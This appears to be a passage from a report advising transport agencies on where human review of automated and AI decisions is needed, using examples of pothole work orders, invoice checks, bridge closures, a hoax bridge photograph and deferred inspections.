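| Tested performance | How often is the system wrong on this agency's own assets and in the same conditions? | Often, or nobody knows |
| Independence | Does the reviewer have evidence other than the AI's answer? | Yes |

A good check matters more when an error would be severe or hard to reverse, and it is needed more often when the system makes more errors in testing. The other criteria determine whether a person at the end of the process can provide that check. If an error could kill someone and the reviewer has no way to see it, the agency needs a different safeguard, such as a site visit or a second sensor that works differently.

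For this reason an agency should not add the answers up into a single score, as TxDOT's sample system for choosing projects does.

Many decisions also need one set of answers for an action and another for its reverse, because an error in one direction does far more harm than an error in the other. Examples include issuing or cancelling a repair order and closing or reopening a bridge.

### A pothole agent and an unread invoice

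Egge and colleagues imagine an AI agent that acts on potholes found in dashcam footage. It creates a work order, plans the crew's route and adjusts the schedule for the weather. Over time it learns which repairs need warm days and which workers have lifting restrictions.

If the agent mistakes a shadow for damage and sends a crew to repair it, the crew will see an undamaged road and leave. Because the crew makes the final check, there is little safety reason for a supervisor to approve each order first, although every wasted trip exposes workers to traffic. Approval may still save money. If the agent issues 1,000 orders a month, 3% of them are false and a wasted trip costs $200, the false orders cost $6,000 a month. A supervisor who spends ten seconds on each photograph could review all 1,000 orders in under three hours and catch most of the false ones.

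Cancelling or postponing a repair order is riskier than creating one or scheduling it earlier, because no crew will visit to discover the mistake. A deep pothole left unrepaired on a fast road can throw a motorcyclist. The agency could let the AI agent create orders and schedule them earlier, but require a person to approve cancellations and long delays.

TxDOT's plan to process matching invoices automatically looks reasonable by these criteria. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 such invoices a year and 20 are wrong by an average of $1,000, a loss of $20,000. Having a person review each invoice for ten minutes, at $50 an hour, would cost about $83,000. The agency can usually recover an overpayment, and paying on time avoids late fees. It should still send very large invoices to a person and audit a random sample of the rest. TxDOT is stricter about at least one less important task, since a person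 must approve the list of old files before a program moves them from a server to an archive.

The invoice check works only if the records are independent. A receipt is evidence only if somebody confirmed that the contractor did the work. TxDOT also plans to have software create monthly receipts for some contractors. If the software created a receipt from the same data as the invoice, the two would match even if the contractor had not done the work.

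### Closing a bridge and reopening it

Seattle's transportation department (SDOT) closed the West Seattle High-Rise Bridge to traffic in March 2020 because of growing cracks. It then fitted sensors to measure the cracks and the bridge's movement while crews worked to stabilize it. SDOT's *New intelligent monitoring system on West Seattle High-Rise Bridge* (2020) describes an alarm that would stop work until someone had inspected the bridge, understood the cause and judged it safe to continue. A more serious alarm could lead to an evacuation of the surrounding area.

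Closing a bridge automatically when an alarm indicates it may be failing can be safer than waiting for a person. If 2,000 vehicles an hour use the bridge and an engineer needs 30 minutes to confirm the alarm, 1,000 vehicles will cross in that time. If the alarm is false, the closure delays drivers. An agency still has to plan for closures that could block an ambulance or a wildfire evacuation, and for barriers that could drop in front of fast traffic and cause a crash. Frequent false alarms could also lead staff to switch the system off.

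Automatic reopening is much more dangerous than automatic closure because a bridge can be damaged even when its sensor readings are normal. An acoustic sensor, for example, detects a wire as it snaps, but the signal soon returns to normal while the wire remains broken. SDOT warned that its sensors could not detect problems such as hidden voids or the depth of a crack, and that engineers had to interpret the readings. Software that reopened the bridge whenever movement returned to normal could therefore reopen it with such damage undetected.

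Medienservice Sachsen (2025), the press service of the German state of Saxony, reports that officials ordered inspections of bridges similar to one that collapsed in Dresden in September 2024. That November, a special inspection of a bridge over the Elbe at Bad Schandau found cracks near its tensioned steel, and officials closed it at once. They let traffic return five months later, in April 2025, after a load test and a further check by state-appointed examiners, with a limit of 7.5 tonnes per vehicle.

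A neighbouring bridge over the railway now has its own warning system, with acoustic sensors that detect breaking steel and raise an alarm automatically. The state's road authority, the Landesamt für Straßenbau und Verkehr, announced the sensors in *Mehr Sicherheit für Bad Schandau* (2025). They add to an earlier precaution, which engineers chose from their own calculations, of restricting traffic on the bridge to a single lane.

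Automatic reopening can be reasonable if the sensor measures the danger itself. Some mountain roads close when radar detects an avalanche and reopen soon after the radar shows that the snow has stopped far above the road. If the snow may have reached the road, the road stays closed until a person has checked it.

### A fake photograph in Lancaster

In December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook northwest England, and a photograph on social media appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge. They found no damage, but the stoppage delayed 32 trains (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025). Two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS wrote that the image was probably AI-generated but that nobody had verified its origin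 (*When a fake photo stops the trains*, 2025).

Stopping the trains was the right decision given what Network Rail knew. A collapse could have killed many people, while a 90-minute delay was easy to recover from. Inspecting the bridge was also better than trying to find out whether the photograph was real, because a fake image doesn't prove that a bridge is sound, especially after an earthquake, and a real one might show a different bridge.

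The UK's rail minister, Lord Hendy, said Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), he said that AI and public reports "do not replace evidence". He added that while staff are on their way, Network Rail uses quicker sources, including train drivers, cameras and structural sensors.

Those sources will matter more if hoaxes become common. One hoax a week would delay more than 1,600 trains a year if the response stayed the same. A fixed camera that shows the whole bridge could rule out a missing section of wall within minutes, but not a crack underneath.

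### Advice to skip an inspection

Suppose a model predicts that 400 of an agency's 1,000 bridges can wait four years for their next inspection instead of two, and federal rules allow the longer interval. An engineer reads the forecast for each bridge and approves all 400. This satisfies a rule that a human must validate every output, but the engineer has seen only old ratings and a forecast based on them. If a crack has opened since the last inspection, the file won't show it, and nobody will inspect the bridge for another two years.

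The agency could test the advice by choosing 80 of the 400 bridges at random and inspecting them on the old schedule. If inspectors missed no serious damage and found none, the agency could be 95% confident that no more than 13 of the 400 bridges had serious damage. That would be acceptable for something like faded signs, but not for steel bridges on which one broken beam could bring down a span. The agency should keep inspecting those bridges until another method has been shown to find the same damage.

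The track waiver raises a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. If a railroad drops one of its two weekly track inspections, an inspector still comes within about a week, whereas a crack in a bridge would have two extra years to grow.

The same model would be much safer if the agency used it only to bring inspections forward. If it wrongly flagged a sound bridge, the agency would lose a day's work, and the inspector would see the mistake on arrival.
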